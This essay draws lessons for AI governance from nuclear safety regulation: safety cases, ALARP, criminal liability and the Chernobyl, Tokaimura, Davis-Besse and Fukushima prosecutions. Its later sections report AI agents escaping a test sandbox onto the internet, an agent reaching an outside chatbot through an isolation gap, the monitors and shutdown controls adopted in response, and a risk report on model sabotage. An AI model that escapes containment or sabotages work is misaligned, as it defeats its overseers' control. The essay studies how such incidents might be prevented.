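A simplified version of the reasoning, with partly invented numbers, starts with the claim that both systems will fail together no more than once in every 10 million emergencies. The argument is that the software system fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies, that the simpler system fails at most once in 10,000, and that nothing makes them fail together. If so, the chance that both fail is

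1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

Part of the evidence comes from testing. Suppose engineers simulate 4,600 different emergencies and the software responds correctly every time. If it really failed once in 1,000 emergencies, the chance of such a perfect record would be

0.999^4,600 ≈ 1%.

The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the software fails less often than that, as long as the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000, they would need about 46,000 tests without a failure. The company originally wanted to claim one in 10,000 for Sizewell B's software but later settled for one in 1,000, which was easier to support and which the rest of the plant's design could tolerate. Independent specialists also analysed the code, because testing cannot cover every situation.

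The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that nothing makes the two systems fail together. Suppose whenever the software fails, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the same cause, such as a fire, has also disabled the second system. The chance that both fail then rises from 1 in 10 million to at least 1 in 100,000. A reviewer would therefore ask whether the systems share sensors, cables, power supplies or a maintenance team. Both systems also rely largely on the same control rods dropping into the reactor, so separate evidence is needed that the rods will drop.

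### When the plant changes

A safety case is about a particular plant, so it can become false when the plant changes. Under condition 22, the operator sorts proposed modifications by how much harm they could do if the engineers got them wrong. It can approve minor ones itself but sends the most serious to the nuclear safety committee and to ONR.

Sizewell B stops about every 18 months to refuel and needs ONR's consent to start again. In 2021 its current operator, EDF, found unexpected wear in some steel parts of the mechanism that moves the control rods. EDF kept the reactor shut for about three months longer than planned while it dealt with the problem.

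Accidents elsewhere can also make a safety case out of date. Hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings at Fukushima in 2011, and EDF later fitted Sizewell B with devices that remove hydrogen without electricity. About every ten years, the operator must review the whole safety case, compare the plant with modern standards and make any reasonably practicable improvements.

Under rules like these, OpenAI could not have restarted its tests so easily. Its argument for running them depended on the sandbox containing the agents, and after the crash on 4 July the company could no longer assume that it would. Before resuming, OpenAI would have had to explain why agents that had found one unknown flaw would not find another.

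### How safe is safe enough?

Inspectors at the regulator, ONR, use its Safety Assessment Principles to judge safety cases. ONR is replacing its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) and published a draft of the new version, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), in July. The draft keeps the old edition's two levels for the risk of fatal accidents. Inspectors regard a risk above the higher level as unacceptable and will not press for improvements if it is below the lower one.

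| Risk from radiation accidents at a site | Unacceptable above | No further pressure below |
|---|---|---|
| That a particular person dies | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| That 100 or more people die | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

An operator whose plant meets the higher level must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, for example when a neighbour's risk of death is 1 in 50,000 a year. The levels are not law, and an old plant that exceeds one may keep running for a time if the operator can show that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term.

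These numbers are less certain than they look, because nobody can observe how often a once-in-10-million-years event happens. Engineers calculate them by combining the probabilities of smaller failures, as with the two shutdown systems. If they miss a fault or a connection between failures, the result can be badly wrong. ONR therefore does not let operators rely on numbers alone. It also expects several independent barriers, so that a mistake about one need not lead to a disaster.

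For normal operation, the draft (ONR, 2026) proposes that inspectors stop pressing for reductions once a member of the public receives no more than 0.1 millisieverts of radiation a year from a site, up from 0.02 in the old edition. The government had called the old figure overly cautious, because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

### How ALARP differs from negligence

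The duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from older law on workplace safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The law required mine owners to make such roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held the board liable to the miner's widow because it had not shown that securing the roadway would have cost too much relative to the danger.

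Lord Justice Asquith explained that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble a precaution would take. The owner may leave the precaution out only if that sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, quotes the court's further point that cost counts for less as the risk increases.

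Judge Hand compared the same two things two years earlier, but he did not require the cost to be grossly larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident at a nuclear plant would cost £10 billion. A new cooling system would cut the yearly chance of it from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 for the plant's remaining 60 years. Ignoring the usual discount for future losses, the new system averts an expected loss of

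1/100,000 × £10 billion × 60 = £6 million.

If a safety measure costs £30 million and that is more than its expected benefit, an operator that leaves it out is not negligent under Hand's formula. Under ALARP, the operator may leave it out only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which depends on how much larger than the benefit the cost must be to meet that test.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* treats this mainly as a matter of judgement, and British regulators have never adopted a single multiplier. The best-known figures come from evidence that the Health and Safety Executive, then responsible for nuclear safety, gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. The Executive suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

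| Test | Most the operator must spend to avert £6 million of loss | Must it install the £30 million system? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand's formula | £6 million | No |
| ALARP, low risk to the public | £12 million | No |
| ALARP, risk to workers | £18 million | No |
| ALARP, high risk to the public | £60 million | Yes |

ALARP is therefore stricter than negligence, but in this example it changes the result only where the public already faces a high risk. ONR also holds rich and poor companies to the same standard, so an operator cannot argue that it is too poor to pay for a precaution.

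Most decisions don't require this arithmetic, because operators usually satisfy ONR by following "relevant good practice", which means precautions that normally reduce a similar risk far enough. It need not be the best practice anywhere, and operators may do something else if it is equally safe. Good practice helps much less with new technology, where the operator has to argue from first principles. An AI developer would have to do the same for most of what its agents do.

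Some lawyers doubt that the law requires gross disproportion. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about factory noise, Lord Mance said the phrase added something the statute did not contain. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, took up this point in November 2025. It proposed asking simply whether a measure is proportionate to the risk, according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. Part of the motive was cost. EDF says it had to make 7,000 changes to its French reactor design to meet British rules at Hinkley Point C, the plant it is building in Somerset.

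In March, the UK government promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation without reducing protection for workers or the public. At the end of September, a think tank found that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly, and that some clarifications about risk were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026).

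If Parliament eventually allowed operators to stop adding safety measures as soon as the costs exceeded the benefits, ALARP would require about as much care as negligence law does. The £30 million system would then be optional in every row of the table. But the operator would still have to do the calculation before any accident and defend it to a regulator.

### A crime without an accident

The duty behind ALARP is also part of the criminal law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer in Britain to protect its workers, and anyone else its work affects, from risks to their health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable. A company that fails to do so commits an offence and can receive an unlimited fine.

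The prosecution does not have to prove that anybody was hurt. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum had failed to maintain its air conditioning cooling towers properly, so bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease could have escaped into the surrounding streets. The prosecution did not prove that anybody had breathed them in, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because exposing the public to the possibility of danger was enough. The risk must still be reasonably foreseeable, as the court confirmed in a 2011 case about a death in a sweet factory.

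The Act also shifts part of the burden of proof to the company. Once the prosecution has shown that the company exposed people to a risk, section 40 requires the company to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is an easier standard than the prosecution has to meet. In a negligence claim, the victim bears the burden of proof.

A law like this would cover near misses, which tort law does not. OpenAI would also have had to prove that turning on monitors it already used elsewhere was not reasonably practicable, which would have been difficult.

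The 1974 Act already applies to AI companies that employ people in Britain, but it covers only risks to health and safety, so copying a company's data would not be an offence under it. A British developer could in principle commit an offence if its agents might escape and disrupt a hospital, though a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the danger to patients was real and foreseeable.

### American licensing

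American nuclear law relies more on set rules. The applicant must also submit a long safety analysis, but the NRC has traditionally specified much of what that analysis must show. For example, NRC rules for ordinary water-cooled reactors have long required that the metal around the fuel stay at or below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if a pipe bursts and the reactor loses its cooling water. In Britain, the operator would propose a limit and defend it.

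A fixed limit makes it easier to tell whether a company has complied, and the company knows in advance what will satisfy the regulator. But somebody must first understand the technology well enough to choose the limit, which would be even harder for AI agents than for reactors. Rules for water-cooled reactors also fit other designs badly, so companies that want to cool a reactor with gas or molten salt have had to seek exemptions or wait for new rules.

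The two countries also treat improvements to existing plants differently. If an American plant is already adequately safe, the NRC can generally order a change only after showing that the safety gain would be substantial and would justify the cost. In Britain, the operator has to explain why it should not make the change.

The United States does have a rule that sounds like ALARP. For about 50 years, the NRC has required companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the NRC has proposed dropping the rule as part of the Trump administration's effort to revive nuclear power, partly to supply AI data centres. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Brumfiel that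 the idea was fair but in practice had forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures, partly because people disagree about what is reasonable.

### Can a safety case become paperwork?

The best-known failure of a safety case concerned an aircraft. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have revealed it.

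Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated the loss for the government, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence with advice from another company, QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems delivered its reports with about 40% of the hazards unresolved. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

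The episode is a warning for anyone who wants to copy the British system. The Nimrod safety case had an author, an adviser and a customer who were all supposed to look for problems, and each relied too much on the others. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected more broadly that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them look for ways it could fail.

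Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by the people who operate the equipment instead of by consultants. In its guide for inspectors, which has an appendix on the Nimrod's lessons, ONR asks operators to identify weaknesses and excessive optimism in their own arguments. This answers part of Leveson's objection. An inspector who can refuse consent also has less reason than a customer or a paid adviser to accept a weak safety case.

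The paperwork has nevertheless kept growing. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* says that a safety case for an offshore oil or gas installation runs to 400 to 800 pages, and that very few of the workers it protects will read it. Operators are also reluctant to revise these documents, because revisions can reopen questions they had already settled. In March, the government similarly complained that consultancies were writing nuclear safety cases to tick boxes for regulators.

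In June ONR replaced two of its guides on safety cases with a single simpler one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as returning safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents that operators use to run their plants safely. It is too early to know whether this will work. A shorter document is easier to read and challenge, but shortening it will not correct the main failure in the Nimrod's safety case, which was that people did not look hard enough for danger.

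Under the new guide, operators that use AI to draft or analyse a safety case should also disclose this where it matters to safety, and should check the results. A model can write hundreds of plausible pages in minutes, so a company can now produce a safety case without any of its engineers having thought through the argument.

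## The personal duties of nuclear engineers and managers, and the prosecutions

The company that runs a nuclear plant is responsible for its safety case and usually for paying victims. Engineers who are careless with a reactor seldom go to prison, although people who say AI developers should be treated like nuclear engineers often assume they do. Of four well-known prosecutions in the nuclear industry, only the Soviet trial over Chernobyl sent anyone to prison.

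| Case | Who stood trial | State of mind the prosecution had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Five managers and supervisors, one state inspector | Mostly breach of safety rules, without intent to cause harm | Two to ten years in custody |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | The company and six of its staff | Ordinary carelessness at work | Suspended sentences and small fines |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Two engineers and a contractor | Knowingly misleading the regulator | Home confinement or probation for the engineers; contractor acquitted |
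| Fukushima, 2011 | Three senior executives | Ordinary carelessness at work | No convictions |

### What American nuclear staff owe

The main American rule for individuals is a ban on deliberate misconduct, which the NRC (1998) dates to 1991. It covers a plant's employees, contractors, suppliers and consultants. They may not deliberately cause the company to break its licence or the NRC's rules, or give the company or the NRC information they know to be wrong or incomplete in a way that matters.

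According to eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct*, the government's online text of the regulation, the act or omission must be intentional, and the person must know that it would cause a violation or break a required procedure. A technician commits deliberate misconduct if he knowingly skips tightening a valve and signs a form saying he did it, even if a colleague notices and tightens the valve. Forgetting to tighten it would be careless but not deliberate misconduct, even if the valve later burst. The NRC can bar a person who breaks this rule from nuclear work, and a wilful violation can also be a crime. The NRC has put the same ban on deliberate misconduct into its newer rules for advanced reactors.

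Senior people have an extra duty under Part 21 of the NRC's regulations. A director or responsible officer who learns of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard must make sure the NRC hears about it within two days and receives a written report within 30. The rule covers companies that make safety equipment as well as those that run plants. Directors who "knowingly and consciously" fail to report can be fined personally, but the fine is a civil penalty, not a criminal conviction.

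The people at a reactor's controls need a personal licence as well. To get one, they must pass a medical, a written examination and a practical test that usually includes a simulator. The licence lasts six years, and the NRC can suspend or revoke it. In 1988 the NRC fined 33 operators at the Peach Bottom plant up to $1,000 each, after finding operators asleep there.

Under section 50.7, a company may not sack or otherwise punish an employee for raising a safety concern with managers, the NRC or Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate them and pay lost wages.

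### Britain's stricter rule

In Britain, ordinary carelessness at work can be a crime. Section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employee, including nuclear engineers, to take reasonable care for their own safety and that of anyone their work affects. An employee who breaks this duty can be jailed for up to two years, even if nobody was hurt.

When a company commits an offence under the Act, section 37 makes a director or manager guilty too if they agreed to it, knowingly let it happen or caused it by neglect. A director who did not know about a danger can still be guilty if the circumstances should have made them ask. But "manager" has a narrow meaning. In *R v Boal* (1992), which concerned similar wording in a fire safety law, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an assistant manager at a London bookshop because he ran the shop day to day but did not decide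 the company's policy.

An engineer whose carelessness kills somebody could also face a charge of manslaughter, but only if the carelessness was gross.

British nuclear prosecutions have usually targeted companies. In 2024, for example, a court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 for poor cybersecurity between 2019 and 2023, but nobody at the company stood trial. ONR had found no evidence that anyone exploited the weaknesses.

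### The Chernobyl trial

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, while its staff were testing whether the slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps after a loss of electricity. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months. In July 1987 a judge from the Soviet Supreme Court tried six men in the town of Chernobyl, inside the evacuated zone.

The main charge was breaking safety rules at an "explosion-prone" enterprise, which carried up to ten years in custody if people died. The prosecution had to prove that the defendants broke the rules but not that they wanted an accident. The law was not written for nuclear plants, so officials first had to classify the plant as explosion-prone.

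The court sentenced three men to ten years in a labour camp: Viktor Bryukhanov, the director of the Chernobyl plant; Nikolai Fomin, the chief engineer; and Anatoly Dyatlov, Fomin's deputy, who had supervised the test. It also convicted Bryukhanov of abuse of power for understating the radiation after the explosion. The head of the night shift received five years, and the head of the reactor workshop received three. A state inspector at the plant received two years for negligence. The two men who had operated the reactor's controls had died from radiation before the trial.

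None of the reactor's designers stood trial, though their design had a serious fault. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction, because of the way the control rods entered the core. Tests at another plant had revealed this in 1983, but the designers had neither fixed it nor properly warned the operators. In 1986 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the accident mainly on the operators. By 1992 they blamed the design much more, and had concluded that some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule.

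The trial shows what a state can do when it wants to blame a plant's staff, but it is poor evidence of how an independent court would treat a careless engineer. Soviet leaders had publicly blamed the staff a year before the trial began. The operators had made serious mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes more dangerous, and the state punished only the operators in court.

### Tokaimura: carelessness was enough

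JCO, a Japanese company, made nuclear fuel at Tokaimura, northeast of Tokyo. On 30 September 1999 two of its workers, Hisashi Ouchi and Masato Shinohara, used buckets to pour a uranium solution into a tank that was the wrong shape for it. The tank then held about seven times the permitted amount of uranium, which started a chain reaction that continued for about 20 hours. Both men died of radiation injuries.

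Prosecutors charged six staff with professional negligence causing death. In Japan, this offence requires only a failure to take the care that a person's job demands, not gross carelessness. The defendants ranged from Kenzo Koshijima, the head of the plant, to Yutaka Yokokawa, who led the work that day and received a heavy dose of radiation. All six pleaded guilty.

In March 2003 the Mito District Court gave Koshijima three years in prison, suspended for five years, and a fine of 500,000 yen. The others received suspended sentences of two to three years. The court also fined JCO 1 million yen, then about $8,500. The Japan Times' *Six JCO employees sentenced over fatal '99 nuclear accident* (2003) reports that prosecutors had sought four years for Koshijima. The judges thought heavy sentences would make no sense, because JCO's former and current executives were equally responsible for its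 poor safety procedures.

That reasoning is fair to the six defendants, but the executives whom the judges considered equally responsible were not on trial. VOA's *6 Given Suspended Prison Terms for Fatal Japanese Nuclear Accident* (2003) reports that the light sentences angered public interest groups.

CNIC's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, from a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, criticises the trial for looking at too few people. JCO's customer, a state nuclear corporation, wanted the solution in uniform batches of 40 litres so that each batch needed only one quality test. JCO's staff first blended the solution in small cans, later in a storage column, and finally in the tank where the chain reaction started. Of the three, only the tank had a shape that made a chain reaction likely. CNIC adds that one of the officials who reviewed the building's safety was on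 loan from the customer, and that the court called no witnesses from the customer's or the regulator's staff.

The judges rejected the argument that the government was partly to blame, because JCO had departed from the procedure the government had authorised. This was a good reason to convict JCO's staff, since the customer had asked for uniform batches but had not asked staff to use buckets to make them. But it does not explain why nobody examined how the customer's demands and a weak safety review helped cause the accident.

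### Davis-Besse: a crime of words

At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, acid leaking from the cooling system had been eating into the reactor's steel lid for years. In August 2001, after cracks were found at a similar plant, the NRC warned operators to look for the same cracking. It wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to let the plant keep running until a refuelling stop early in 2002.

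During that stop, workers found a hole in the lid the size of a football. Only a thin steel lining was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water. Nobody was hurt, but Electricity Forum's *Nuclear facility workers indicted* cites an NRC estimate that the lining would have failed within two to 22 months.

In January 2006 a grand jury charged two FirstEnergy engineers and a contractor with "knowingly and willfully" misleading the NRC, as the NRC (2006) recorded in its own case against one of the engineers. The grand jury did not charge them over the corrosion itself, and letting a reactor corrode through carelessness would not have been a federal crime. The maximum sentence for each count was five years.

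That engineer, David Geisen, managed design engineering at the plant and helped prepare the documents and presentations that won the delay. According to the Department of Justice, he falsely told the NRC that past inspections were good enough to show the plant could run safely until February or March 2002. A jury convicted him on three counts. His sentence was four months' home confinement, three years' probation and 200 hours of community service (Department of Justice, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying*, 2008).

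Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling systems, received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. The jury acquitted the contractor. An appeals court upheld both engineers' convictions in 2010. In *United States v. Siemaszko*, it held that there was enough evidence against Siemaszko (Gibbons, 2010).

Geisen's case shows how hard it can be to decide what an engineer knew. A jury convicted him of making false statements after the judge said it could do so if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The NRC had also barred him from nuclear work for five years, but its rule on deliberate misconduct requires actual knowledge. In 2009 an NRC licensing board lifted the ban because the NRC's staff had not proved that he knew his statements were false.

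Geisen's lawyers argued in a brief to the US Supreme Court, published by the NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, that thousands of mid-level managers deal with officials every day, and that a careless one could become a criminal if failing to prepare properly before helping with a submission counts as deliberate ignorance. The Supreme Court did not take the case. The lawyers' worry is reasonable, but a manager who vouches for an inspection he hasn't checked is doing something worse than making an engineering mistake, because the regulator cannot inspect everything itself and relies on his word.

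No senior executive was charged. FirstEnergy paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, and the NRC had already fined it $5.45 million. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about FirstEnergy's finances had influenced the agency's decision to let the plant keep running.

People also disagree about whether Siemaszko deserved the blame. World Nuclear News' *Siemaszko found guilty in Davis-Besse case* described him as an engineer who neglected his inspections and lied about it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that monitors nuclear safety, defended him, saying he had tried to get the lid cleaned properly.

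### Fukushima and the 15.7-metre wave

The Fukushima case came closest to testing whether an executive can be guilty of a crime for failing to prevent a nuclear disaster. Public prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but Japan lets panels of ordinary citizens review such decisions. A panel voted twice to prosecute three former executives of TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, so court-appointed lawyers brought the case in 2016.

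The defendants were the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. They were charged with professional negligence, as in the Tokaimura case. The prosecution blamed them for injuries to 13 people in the explosions and the deaths of 44 patients, nearly all of whom died because of long and difficult evacuations.

The main evidence was a warning that a large tsunami could hit the Fukushima plant. In 2002 a government earthquake research body estimated a 20% chance, over 30 years, of a large tsunami-causing earthquake somewhere along a stretch of the Japan Trench that included the sea off Fukushima. In 2008 a TEPCO affiliate used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main buildings stood on ground only 10 metres above the same reference level.

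In June 2008, engineers explained the result to Muto and told him that a wall alone would have to be about 10 metres high to keep out the water. Muto decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the earthquake assessment before TEPCO committed to any construction. TEPCO did not report the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in 2019, and an appeal failed in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him. In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) unanimously upheld the other two acquittals.

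### Why the warning was not enough

The courts asked whether the executives could have foreseen a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level, and decided that the 2002 assessment did not show one. The research body had offered little evidence that an earthquake capable of causing such a tsunami could happen off Fukushima, where none was on record, and had itself rated the reliability of that part of its assessment as fairly low. Regulators and local governments had not fully adopted the assessment either.

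The court-appointed lawyers did not prove that a sea wall or other works would have been ready by March 2011, so they had to argue that TEPCO should have shut the plant down until it was protected. This made the case much harder to win. The appeal judges reasoned that shutting down a major power station is so serious a step that it requires a strong warning, especially since TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity.

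Judge Hand's formula leads to a similar result. In a separate lawsuit, a court put part of the cost of the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. One estimate TEPCO received in 2004 gave the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres as slightly under 1 in 100,000, while another, delivered after the accident, gave slightly under 1 in 10,000. Even at the higher figure, the expected loss was about

1/10,000 × 13.3 trillion yen = 1.3 billion yen a year.

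Replacing the electricity from a plant this large would have cost far more than that. But over 20 years the expected loss comes to about 27 billion yen, which could have justified watertight doors or a backup generator on higher ground. At the lower probability, the expected loss over 20 years is only 2.7 billion yen, so whether these precautions were justified depends heavily on an estimate that nobody could check.

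The courts also described the danger narrowly. If they had asked whether flooding might one day knock out the plant's power, the question would have been easier to answer, since a group that studied flooding risks had already urged companies to consider tsunamis larger than their plans assumed. That would have been enough to require cheap precautions, but probably not a shutdown.

Many Fukushima residents were unhappy with the result. Newsday reported that a leader of the campaign to prosecute called the final ruling "cold blooded". The criminal law scholar Masahide Maeda described the question of criminal liability as borderline in *東電原発事故刑事控訴審* (2023), his commentary on the failed appeal. After the Supreme Court's decision, he wrote in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025) that he had expected the acquittals because of earlier Japanese rulings on negligence.

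### A different charge

One Supreme Court judge, Koichi Kusano, agreed that the executives were not guilty as charged but suggested a different charge might have succeeded. He thought TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre estimate promptly, because the regulator had told nuclear companies in 2006 to reassess their plants against earthquakes and tsunamis and report the results. TEPCO withheld the estimate for more than two years and ten months.

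Kusano then worked out what a prompt report might have changed:

1. The government could have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against a tsunami of that height.
2. Each reactor had to stop for an official inspection at least every 13 months, and could not restart until it met the government's technical standards.
3. All the threatened reactors would therefore have been shut down within 13 months of the order, well before March 2011.
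4. Reactors that had been off for a long time need less cooling, so the loss of power might not have led to the explosions.

The first step is the weak point. Kusano admitted that the government might not have issued the order, and the regulator's record gives some reason to doubt that it would have. In 2002 the regulator asked TEPCO to calculate the effect of the new earthquake assessment, but dropped the request after a TEPCO engineer argued against it for about 40 minutes and the company proposed to deal with the matter in longer-term research.

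Even so, the executives' duty under Kusano's charge would have been simpler. They would only have had to pass on an alarming number to the people whose job was to judge it, without deciding whether the seismologists were right or whether to close a power station. American directors have a similar duty under Part 21, although it concerns defects and carries only a civil penalty.

### The 13-trillion-yen award

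TEPCO's shareholders also sued five former directors for the company's losses from the accident. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, then nearly $100 billion. The sum covered the costs of decommissioning the plant, compensating victims and decontaminating land. The court did not hold the fifth director liable because he had taken up his duties too late for his instructions to have prevented the accident.

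No director could have paid more than a tiny fraction of the award, so it mattered mainly as a finding of fault. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned it for much the same reason that the criminal case had failed. The judges did not accept that the directors could have foreseen a tsunami risk urgent enough to require a shutdown.

The evidence on expert opinion was more mixed than this may suggest. In 2008, engineers asked eight seismologists how much weight they gave each of three possibilities.

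| Where a tsunami-causing earthquake could occur | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Only off the coasts where one had happened before | 32.5% |
| Anywhere along the trench, but weaker in the south | 28.75% |
| Anywhere along the trench, equally strong | 38.75% |

Together the seismologists gave about two-thirds of the weight to the view that such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima. That is worrying for a nuclear plant, but they were judging where an earthquake could happen, not how soon. The High Court found that nobody involved had felt any urgency, including the engineers who had recommended protecting the plant. Those engineers mainly expected the experts reviewing TEPCO's safety check to insist on protection.

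The High Court also refused to extend the strict liability in nuclear law from the company to its directors, who have to repay the company only if they were at fault. The judges added that courts should hold directors to a heavier standard from now on, and require less specific foresight to find them liable, because the accident has shown what can happen. Under that standard, a director who received the same estimate today might well be found liable.

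### Who gets the blame?

Prosecutors have rarely charged the most junior staff alone. At Chernobyl and Tokaimura they charged the head of the plant as well as the people supervising the work, and at Fukushima the defendants had run the company. People outside the plant, such as the reactor's designers, the customer or the regulator, most often avoided trial. At Davis-Besse, the company's executives also avoided trial.

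The main objection to these prosecutions is that they can make scapegoats of the people closest to the accident. Those people have usually broken some rule, and a prosecutor can prove that more easily than a flawed design or years of pressure to save money. Convicting them may also let everyone else treat the matter as settled. Fear of prosecution can discourage staff from reporting mistakes, for the same reasons that pilots were reluctant to admit theirs to the FAA.

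The argument for prosecution is strongest where damages work badly, as they do against a judgment-proof company. Even when a company does pay, insurers or shareholders bear much of the cost, but a manager cannot pass a prison sentence on to them. After Geisen's conviction, Ronald Tenpas, a senior Justice Department official, argued more narrowly that the NRC's oversight depends on honest information, so people who conceal or falsify information must face consequences.

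Tenpas's argument is more convincing than a general claim that prison makes engineers careful. Engineers can easily avoid lying but cannot avoid every mistake, and most already have strong reasons not to cause a meltdown. There have been so few prosecutions of either kind that their deterrent effect is hard to measure.

A trial can be useful even when it ends in acquittal. In *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*, Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama (2020) rejected the prosecutors' view that the first acquittals proved the case should never have gone to court. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* notes that seismologists and TEPCO's own employees testified about the warnings the company had received. Without the trial, the public might have learned much less about the June 2008 meeting. However, a public inquiry with the power to call witnesses could uncover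 the same facts without threatening anyone with prison.

The OpenAI staff who advised in June 2026 that the hacking test did not need to be stopped would probably have committed no offence under the American nuclear rules, because a bad judgement is not deliberate misconduct. A British-style duty of reasonable care would put them at greater risk of prosecution, along with any manager whose neglect led to the restart on 7 July, if it covered damage to computers as well as danger to people.

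The defence that worked for TEPCO's executives would be weaker for OpenAI's managers. TEPCO had a disputed estimate of a wave that had never reached the plant, whereas OpenAI's agents had already escaped onto the internet. The Fukushima prosecution also had to argue that TEPCO should have closed a power station, while OpenAI could have taken much less disruptive precautions. A duty like the one Kusano described would be easier still to apply, because a prosecutor would need to show only that a senior manager knew agents had escaped and did not report it.

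## Safety cases at AI companies

OpenAI still does not need a regulator's permission to test hacking agents. But OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to write documents that resemble a nuclear operator's safety case, and outsiders check some of them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, openly borrows the idea. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability adds complexity, making it hard to write them as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

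### From research to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. In the first, research, the model works in isolation. In the second, staff may use it for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The third is public release. Before a model enters the second or third stage, a safety review must find that both the model and its safeguards are good enough. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

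The evidence differs by stage. OpenAI thinks it cannot yet rely on a research model to behave well, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Before staff use the model, OpenAI checks whether it tries to bypass security limits and replays records of real programming work to see how it acts. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results, and outside groups test the most capable models.

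The July break-in prompted these changes. OpenAI now monitors everything its most advanced models do during research, so a test like the one in July should no longer run without monitoring.

A smaller incident soon tested the new arrangements. On 20 September an agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and the order is automatic if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic order matters more than the 35-second limit, because in both June and September the monitors worked but people were slow to act on their alerts.

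### Risk reports and outside assessors

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and gives its reasons. In the first, published in October 2025, it examined whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or its customers' work. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR, which reviewed the report, broadly agreed.

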